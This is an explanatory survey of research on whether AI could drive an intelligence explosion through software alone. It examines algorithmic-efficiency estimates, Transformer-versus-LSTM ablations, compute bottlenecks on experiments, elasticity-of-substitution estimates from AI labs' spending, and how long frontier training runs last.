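Some of this spread is real, because post-training has added large gains. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the change from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Reasoning models also cost much more to run. But 3.5 and 10 are both estimates for the whole process, and after two years they would differ by a factor of eight. Cunningham and colleagues list them without error ranges and warn that nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into models released since 2024. Any error in T causes a proportional error in A, so if a developer used twice as much compute as outsiders think, its algorithms are half as efficient as they appear.

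### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters) built from modern components. They then performed ablations, replacing one component at a time with an older alternative and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

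| Modern component | Older alternative | Compute saved by the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's main operation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
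| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

These savings did not multiply. Multiplying the losses from reverting four components separately predicted a 3.55-fold loss, but reverting them together caused only a 1.33-fold loss. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't match. Replacing one component in an otherwise modern model can therefore exaggerate how much that component contributed to progress. The NanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem because its contributors measured each improvement on top of the earlier ones.

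The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can relate each word directly to the words before it. At this small scale, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Published estimates suggest further gains of at most 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, about 1.7 times from better ways of dividing text into fragments, and up to 3 times from better data. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 80 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000 times, which is nearly 300 times larger.

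### The same inventions at larger scale

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high error and 29-fold at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach. Its error falls along a steeper power law, so the advantage keeps growing with compute. Extrapolating the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60-fold, and another group had estimated between 20- and 50-fold for runs of about 10^19 operations.

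The benefit of most other inventions depended little on scale. As compute increased, Transformers with the newer components and those with the older ones improved at nearly the same rate, so the newer components save about the same small factor of compute at every scale tested. The choice between stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, also seemed to matter about equally at all scales.

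The team identified one other scale-dependent change by calculation. Kaplan had advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models. Hoffmann's revision, known as "Chinchilla", recommended splitting it equally between model size and data. Following Kaplan's advice wastes little compute at the model sizes he tested, but the waste grows at larger sizes, and by 2023 the correction reduced the compute needed for training runs 3.7-fold. This figure assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they were.

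Extrapolated to 2023, the combined gains from all the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues counted make training 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM. The change from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7, or about 1,300 together. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts designs, adds a factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

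Ho's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as 3,360. Better data and many small inventions that the team did not test could explain the difference. If Whitfill's correction to Ho's figure is right, the difference disappears.

Cunningham and colleagues write that this work shows "conclusively" that the usual model, C = A · T, is wrong. It does show that the Transformer's advantage over this LSTM widened within the range tested, but the size of the effect in frontier models is much less certain. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, while the team put the large training runs of 2023 at about 10^22. The team therefore extrapolated its curves across nearly five orders of magnitude. The paper's total fell from 6,930 in an earlier version to 3,360, almost entirely because of a new estimate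 of how the LSTM scales.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change how it grows. Researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent much worse than Adam for training Transformers, for example, until better settings nearly closed that gap. Earlier studies also disagree. Several found that changes of architecture hardly affect how steeply error falls with compute, while a 2021 study of speech models found, as the team did, that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs.

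Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier, for pre-training alone. The small-scale figure matches a gain of just under a hundredfold over the eleven years from 2012. The frontier figure looks a little high, because a 3,360-fold gain over the same period comes to 2.1 times a year. The number of operations needed to match GPT-2 fell at a similarly slow rate, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which is independent support for the small-scale figure.

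Scale-dependent improvements also make the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Suppose that a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last, and invents nothing new. The series becomes exponentially more efficient relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with scale, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who extrapolates the comparison with LSTMs would predict rapid algorithmic progress from a period that had none.

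### What happens if compute stops growing

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of dependence on scale. Suppose that ability follows

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. A better algorithm now raises ability only if there is enough training compute to exploit it. Start with A = T = 1, which makes C equal to 1. If researchers make the algorithm a hundred times better while compute stays fixed, min(100, 1) is still 1, so C is still 1. If compute also rises a hundredfold, C is 100 × 100, or 10,000.

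| Change from A = T = 1 | C under the usual model, A · T | C under the extreme model, min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithm 100 times better, compute fixed | 100 | 1 |
| Compute 100 times larger, algorithm fixed | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The models make different predictions only when algorithms improve while compute stays fixed. A software-driven intelligence explosion would be such a case, but the history of frontier models contains no example, because their training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could enlarge its training runs for a while by taking chips from experiments or from serving customers, but eventually it would run out of chips to move.

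This creates a problem for estimates of r, the returns to research effort, which compare past growth in efficiency with past growth in effort. In the extreme model, calculating efficiency as C/T gives min(A, T). If algorithms are ahead of compute, this equals T, so efficiency appears to grow exactly as fast as compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the compute behind notable models. If research effort tripled each year, the estimate of r would be ln 4.1 / ln 3, or about 1.3, which would imply acceleration. Yet with compute fixed, further research would add nothing to ability, so the r that mattered for an explosion would be zero.

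Real progress lies between what the two models describe, since the experiments showed some gain at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has grown about threefold a year, in line with growth in staff and chips. On that assumption, the published estimates of progress imply very different values of r.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
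|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at small scale | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| Pre-training (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3× | 1.00 |
| Whole process (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) | 3.5× | 1.14 |
| Whole process (Ho, 2026) | 10× | 2.10 |

The small-scale rate is relevant even to companies with enormous numbers of chips, because the small experiments are close in size to the large training runs of 2012. Working back from 10^22 operations in 2023, at a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, gives about 2 × 10^15 operations in 2012, roughly the scale of the models in the ablations. The small-scale gain of under a hundredfold is therefore a rough estimate of how much the inventions of the next eleven years would have helped if compute had stopped growing in 2012. An intelligence explosion on today's chips would also begin with compute no longer growing, but at a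 much higher level.

If r were 0.37, full automation would bring a burst of progress that soon faded. Each doubling of efficiency would take about three times as long as the last if λ, the exponent on research effort, were 1, whereas the doublings get shorter in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. Even Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of r, 1.9, would fall to about 0.7 if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of the 2.8 implied by an 8-month doubling time.

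These corrections apply only to pre-training. Much recent progress has come from post-training, and Cunningham and colleagues note that developers have published little about how reinforcement learning scales. Nobody has measured how much the gains behind Ho's figure of 10 times a year depend on large training runs. The r of 2.10 in the table is probably too high simply because research effort has grown faster than threefold a year since companies began using AI agents for research. The evidence therefore supports lowering the older estimates of r for pre-training, perhaps to well below 1, but it is not enough to calculate a corrected value for AI development as a whole.

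### Whether researchers would find other methods

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to grow. No one already knows of an architecture that would produce superintelligence given enough compute, they suggest, because researchers short of compute have little reason to look for one and could not test it if they found it. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors concentrate on techniques that use whatever is plentiful.

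On this explanation, the small-scale rate of 1.5 times a year reflects how little researchers cared about small training runs. If compute had stopped growing in 2012, they would have looked for different inventions, and the gain might have been far more than a hundredfold. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would likewise look for ways to use those chips better. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement may still be possible. Forethought considers scale dependence part of a plausible argument for or against a software-driven explosion, depending on one's other beliefs, but only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress.

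The NanoGPT speedrun gives the reply some support, because its contributors achieved a 31-fold gain on one small model in under two years, far faster than 1.5 times a year. But they started from code with much room for improvement, and they borrowed many techniques that researchers without a growing supply of compute would have to develop themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that some academic researchers already try to get more from small training runs because they cannot afford large ones. Progress at small scale has still been slow. It might speed up if the companies' much larger research staffs, or millions of AIs, worked on the same problem. There may also be a limit to what any method can learn from a given amount of computation, and nobody knows how close current methods are to it.

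### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. These estimates would show how much past progress has favoured large training runs and allow a better correction to r. They would not show the cause, because both explanations predict this pattern. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change what researchers are trying to achieve.

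One design would randomly assign teams to training budgets of, for example, 10^17, 10^19 and 10^21 operations. Each team would use the same amount of research labour to look for the method that gives the lowest error at its own budget. Using AI agents as the researchers would make this affordable, and theirs are the abilities that matter for an explosion. The teams would have to start from methods already well tuned for their budgets, because otherwise those with the least tuned code would make the easiest gains. The experimenter would then test every team's method at all three budgets.

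If researchers can find large gains at whatever scale they search, the teams with small budgets should improve efficiency about as much in training runs of 10^17 operations as the other teams do at 10^21, and their methods should lose part of their advantage in larger runs. This result would remove much of the objection, though only for the kinds of improvement that agents can already find. If large gains are available only at large scale, the teams with small budgets should soon run out of improvements, however much labour they have. That would be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips.

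The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. A training run at the largest budget takes 10,000 times as much compute as one at the smallest, so teams with larger per-run budgets would need far more total compute to run the same number of full-sized trials. If every team had the same total compute instead, the teams with large per-run budgets could hardly test their ideas at full size, and they might make slow progress for that reason alone.

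## Testing research ideas takes large amounts of computing power

AI researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a change to a model will help, so they have to run experiments, and the computing power for those is scarce. Fully automating research would give a developer millions of extra researchers, but it wouldn't provide any more chips for testing their ideas.

Researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, brought this objection into the debate. Their organization's analysis of the returns to software research warned that the simple feedback model assumes AI becomes more efficient through thought alone. If progress also needs experiments, and better software does little to reduce the compute they take, the model overstates the case for acceleration. Besiroglu has also pointed out that in both deep learning and older fields, software has improved at about the same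 rate as hardware has grown, as one would expect if hardware largely determined how fast software improves.

An obvious answer is that AI researchers would get more out of each experiment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Tom Davidson argues against the objection, gives the sceptics' response that a laboratory can improve its use of compute only up to a point. After that, they argue, the easy ideas have gone and each new improvement takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows on a fixed stock of chips.

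### Millions of researchers on one stock of chips

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands of people. The range is wide because nobody knows how much text a model must generate to do a day's research. The team uses a figure of 500,000 tokens, the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI devotes all of its capacity for running models to these researchers, which would leave none for customers.

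Each of these researchers would have little compute for experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Divided among 20 million researchers, that is $2,500 a year each, or just under $7 a day. At a typical rental price of $2 an hour, $7 buys three and a half hours a day on a single H100 chip, whereas a frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. The actual share would be even smaller, since running the researchers would use up much of the same budget.

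The researchers could divide the computing power unequally, with a few running experiments while the rest planned them, wrote code and studied the results. How much this would speed up research depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute as a possible bottleneck only if it and the models' abilities are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other.

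### How well labour can replace compute

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Economists call the formula a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, because σ, the elasticity, stays the same however much of each input a company uses. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

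Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, so F is also 1. Labour then rises to 100 while compute stays fixed.

- If σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2.
- If σ = 1, F is the square root of 100, which is 10.
- If σ = 2, the exponent is ½, and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

The differences widen as labour increases. A company that replaced 4,000 human researchers with 20 million equally good AI researchers would have 5,000 times as much labour.

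| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 5,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 14 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 71 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 1,300 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling that adding labour cannot raise. The ceiling also depends on γ. If a company minimises its research costs, γ equals compute's share of its research spending at the starting point. Ho and Whitfill guessed that this share was about two thirds. At σ = 0.7, setting γ to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.0 to 2.6, while setting it to one third raises the ceiling to 13.

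Whitfill and Wu work out when an explosion can occur with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r, the returns to research effort, must exceed 1, as in the simple feedback model. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1−γ) must exceed 1, where γ is the compute share, so a share of two thirds requires r to be above 3. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off, and progress keeps accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

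Even if research effort has a ceiling, progress could still come in a burst. At σ = 0.83, research effort could rise 32-fold before levelling off, and the slowdown from new ideas becoming harder to find would come later.

### Evidence from factories

Sceptics at first took values of σ from other industries because they lacked data on AI research. Epoch AI researchers cited a 2014 estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. The Epoch researchers argued that an elasticity this low would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

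Forethought gives several reasons why such figures may not apply to AI research. In the underlying data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. Studies over longer periods also tend to find higher values. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms at first cannot make good use of a sudden influx of workers, but gradually invent production methods that suit the new ratio. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

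Manufacturing data also measure only the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers might be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. At σ = 0.7 and equal weights, even unlimited labour raises effort only fivefold, so if the guess is right, this value of σ is too low or the formula leaves out something important about the quality of researchers. But the eight were guessing about a situation that none of them had seen.

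Davidson argues more generally that the ceilings are implausibly low. The economic estimates he has heard of imply a maximum pace between 2 and 100 times today's. He considers a limit below 10 times implausible because abundant labour can be used in so many ways, and he thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute has little effect on the early part of an explosion but may have a large effect later. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

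### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. The price of computation has fallen steeply compared with researchers' pay. If compute can easily do the work of researchers, companies should respond by buying much more compute per employee, and if it can't, the ratio should change less. The relation they estimated is

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

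where H is the number of staff, w is their average pay and p is the price of compute. They collected figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies had increased compute per employee faster than the relative price of compute fell, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. This would make compute and labour good substitutes and remove most of the objection.

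The calculation assumes, however, that an experiment of a given size is as useful today as it was in 2014. As frontier models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about them. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run,

N = x · (research compute / training compute)

where training compute is what the company uses to train its models, and x is the benefit of extrapolating from small tests. If researchers can trust results at a thousandth of the frontier scale, x is 1,000. Training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Companies did not replace the experiments with staff, and the share of their spending that went to wages fell. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result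 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The gap between the two versions survived most of the checks.

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
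| Local wage levels used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The last row weakens the case for easy substitution. If algorithms become more efficient, each dollar of compute buys more research, so the effective price of compute has fallen faster than the rental price of chips. The same growth in compute per employee is then a response to a larger price drop, which implies weaker substitution. With efficiency doubling every 8 months, the estimate drops to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result of 2.58, but in their model an explosion has a ceiling at 0.89 and not at 2.58.

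The near-frontier estimate has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. The news site *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to all four companies in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments, N, is therefore constant at x/3, so nobody can learn from the data how companies trade experiments against staff.

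If research compute is assumed to be a fixed third of training compute, the term for training compute appears on both sides of the equation and can account for everything except staff numbers. The estimate of σ then depends only on whether companies had fewer staff, for a given amount of training compute, when pay was high relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio of research to training compute changed a lot over time. An error by the same factor in every year would not affect the estimate.

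### How laboratories divide their compute

Later estimates suggest that the true ratio is far from one to three, at least if training means the final run that produces a released model. According to Epoch AI, reports based on OpenAI's documents for investors gave its 2024 spending as $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development.

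Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models. The largest run, for GPT-4.5, probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and would have cost just under $400 million at the middle of those ranges. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the total. The other 90 per cent paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

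By this measure, OpenAI spent nine dollars on research for every dollar on final training runs, which is 27 times as high as a ratio of one to three. At least $2.5 billion of the spending labelled "training" did not go into the final run of a released model. The figures are uncertain because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter of the year.

The ratio also seems to change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although each earlier whole-numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Total R&D spending kept rising, so more of it was available for experiments relative to the final run. Such changes could distort the near-frontier estimate.

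Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, as OpenAI did. Both companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
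|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could be between $5 million and $51 million. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

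These shares show that exploration is the main use of research compute, but they don't determine σ. A company might spend heavily on experiments because nothing can replace them, or because they are better value than hiring more people. The figures also measure dollars rather than arithmetic operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers wait between runs, fix bugs or restart failed jobs, so experiments' share of the computation is smaller than their share of the cost. AI researchers who never sleep could recover some of this idle time, but only until the chips were fully used.

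### Better choices and smaller tests

Davidson expects abundant AI labour to design better experiments, discard weak ideas before testing them and stop unpromising runs early. There is some evidence for this, as Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

Choosing experiments better can bring only a limited gain from any given set of ideas. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, a researcher who could recognise the successful ones in advance would get ten times as many improvements from the same compute. Better selection could not exceed that tenfold gain unless it also led to ideas that bring larger improvements. Stopping failing runs early can likewise save at most the compute they would have used. Sceptics can accept that such gains could be large and still expect progress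 to slow afterwards.

Researchers might be able to test many more ideas with the same compute by running smaller experiments. Scaling laws already let developers predict the error of a large model from a series of small ones, and AI researchers might learn to make reliable predictions from even smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this means a higher x. They point out that a constant x, however large, doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. To remove the limit, researchers would have to extrapolate from experiments that were an ever smaller fraction of the size of the frontier run as algorithms improved.

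Extrapolation works best for changes that have the same effect at every scale. An improvement whose benefit grows with the size of the training run may look worthless in a small test. Epoch AI considers such scale-dependent improvements a separate compute bottleneck, which many earlier analyses of an intelligence explosion left out. Small tests at several sizes can still reveal a trend, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers, but predictions far beyond the tested sizes remain uncertain.

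Some routes to better AI may not need large training experiments. Davidson's examples include better scaffolding and training models on data they helped produce. He argues that a bottleneck can stop an explosion only if it blocks every route, since developers will shift to whichever route uses compute best. Sceptics can reply that a route whose experiments need little compute may run out of improvements sooner. A developer that abandons pre-training research also gives up one of the main sources of past progress.

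### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Davidson also argues that more efficient algorithms increase the number of experiments a laboratory can run, as well as the number of AI researchers. When efficiency doubles, training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, so the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips.

Both inputs to the research formula are then proportional to algorithmic efficiency, A. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the value of σ, so research effort rises in proportion to A, just as it does when labour is the only input. An explosion then depends on whether r is above 1, as in the simple feedback model. Even if the inputs were perfect complements, this would not prevent an explosion, because neither input would become scarce relative to the other. The argument holds only if efficiency rises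 equally fast for experiments, which consist largely of training, and for AI researchers, which only require running trained models.

Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs. Suppose a frontier run takes 100 units of compute, a useful experiment takes 1 per cent of that, and the laboratory has 900 units for experiments, enough to run 900. If efficiency doubles and the laboratory keeps training models of the same ability, a frontier run takes 50 units and an experiment takes half a unit, so the laboratory can run 1,800 experiments. But if it uses the gain to train a more able model with the original 100 units, a useful experiment still takes one unit, and the laboratory can still run only 900.

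In Whitfill and Wu's formula, algorithmic efficiency raises effective research compute and effective training compute by the same factor, so it cancels out of N, the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. Better algorithms therefore don't let a laboratory run more of these experiments if it always trains the best model it can.

A laboratory could avoid this for a time by keeping its frontier models at the same level of ability. Each gain in efficiency would then free computing power for more experiments and more AI researchers, and the laboratory would use its improved methods to train a much more capable model only later. At first, the acceleration would make AI researchers cheaper to run rather than more capable. The later jump would depend on whether methods developed at the old frontier still worked at the new one, and improvements that depend on scale might not.

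The objection therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. Chan and colleagues, whose group includes Davidson, consider the evidence on this mixed. They accept that if experiments must grow in proportion, a software-driven explosion looks impossible on the limited data available, but they say more data are needed. Those limited data are based on *The Information*'s ratio of one to three, so they support the conditional claim only weakly.

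Recent theory has not settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyzes when AI systems can take over from human researchers, distinguishing systems that become cheaper to run from systems that can do a larger share of research tasks. It leaves the role of experimental compute to future work.

### The historical record

Forethought notes that over the past ten years, frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably. Davidson argues that if algorithmic progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed, but it has not.

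One possible explanation is that a growing number of researchers, using better extrapolation methods, made up for the missing experiments. This explanation doesn't help the sceptics much, because it means that labour and skill can partly replace near-frontier experiments. A value of σ close to zero is hard to reconcile with a decade of steady progress on fewer and fewer of these experiments.

A better answer is that growing training runs may have hidden a slowdown in algorithmic progress. The usual measures of that progress include gains that appear only at larger scale, and progress at a fixed small scale may have been only about 1.5-fold a year. The world's total compute is also a poor guide to what a leading company could do, because compute has become concentrated in a few firms. In 2024, OpenAI had enough research compute to repeat its final training runs about nine times. Nobody has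 published data on how this ratio changed over time inside the laboratories, which would be needed to test Davidson's argument.

Davidson tentatively puts the probability at 10 to 40 per cent that effective training compute, which combines compute with algorithmic efficiency, will rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. That gain is far larger than the 400-fold rise in efficiency behind Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration, so his estimate does not cover smaller intelligence explosions.

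### What AI researchers say

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Sixteen mentioned possible constraints on the way to autonomous AI research. Eleven named compute, more than any other resource, and five named data. Some of the eleven saw compute as an engineering problem that further scaling would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

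In ten interviews, researchers cited scarce compute as a reason companies might keep their best research models to themselves. Chips that serve customers cannot do research at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company thought $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If he is right, a company would have good reason to move chips from customers to research. This would give it a one-time increase in compute for both experiments and running AI researchers.

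Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI systems. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A workforce that is excellent at writing code but poor at judging ideas would need more experiments per discovery, so the shortage of compute would slow it down more.

The interviews show which obstacles researchers have in mind, but not how strong those obstacles are. The team invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and counted a topic whenever it came up. The interviews also took place before AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading companies.

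### Randomised compute budgets

The effects of compute and labour are hard to separate in historical data, because companies have increased both together. Ho and Whitfill therefore proposed giving each research team a randomly chosen compute budget for all its experiments, rather than varying the size of each training run, and comparing how much the teams improve the software. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

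AI agents make such a trial much easier, because an experimenter can multiply labour at will. A simple version would compare a baseline group with three others: one with ten times as many agents, one with ten times the compute, and one with ten times both. If the weights are equal and progress is proportional to research effort, the formula gives the following results.

| Group | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
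|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the agents | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| Ten times the compute | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| Ten times both | 10× | 10× | 10× |

The weights may differ, and extra agents may duplicate each other's work. With duplication, the group with ten times both inputs would make less than ten times the progress, and the shortfall would measure the loss. Results from the other two groups would then determine both σ and the relative weight of compute. Further groups with 100 or 1,000 times as many agents could test whether σ stays constant over the range that matters for an explosion, which no study of factories has done.

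To measure what more thought would achieve with the same experiments, a test needs separate budgets for running the agents and for experiments. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, each agent decided how to divide its money between the two, so the results show only what a given sum can buy.

A trial on small models would measure σ only for research on small models. To learn whether useful experiments must get larger as frontier models do, someone would have to repeat the trial with larger models and check how well the winning methods work in a full-sized training run. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations have enough compute for this. The companies that do could also provide better evidence without a trial. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI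 researchers. Several years of such reports would replace the fixed ratio of one to three with real data.

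## Training runs that last for months

A developer with plenty of chips for experiments would still have to train each new model, and training takes time as well as compute. A run is a long sequence of steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one adjusted. More chips can share the work of one step, but they can't begin step 1,000 before step 999 has finished. Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed, but beyond a certain size, further increases improve each adjustment very little.

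Some research has to wait until the run ends. Until then, nobody knows for certain how well a new method works at full size, how the model will respond to post-training, or how good a researcher it will be. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on crash programmes to build advanced AI, described how money speeds up research when teams can work on several sub-problems at once and test their ideas quickly, but helps much less when one step must follow another or a step is slow by nature.

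### How long runs last

The largest training runs have been getting longer. In July 2025, Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI examined 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. They expected runs to stop getting longer by around 2027, because beyond a certain length a run isn't worth starting.

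The reasoning dates from 2022. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagined a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date and must decide when to begin. An early start gives more training time, while a late start gives better chips. If chips improve at a continuous rate of g a year and the run lasts L years, then

compute per dollar ∝ L · e^(−gL)

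The first factor grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, on older chips. The product is largest when L = 1/g. The team estimated g at 0.281, which makes the best length about 3.6 years. Better algorithms and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, and their growth rates add to g.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
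|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| All three, if the developer can add new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Developers do not really work to fixed dates, but if many companies start runs at different times, the most impressive model in any given quarter will tend to come from a run that was close to the best length.

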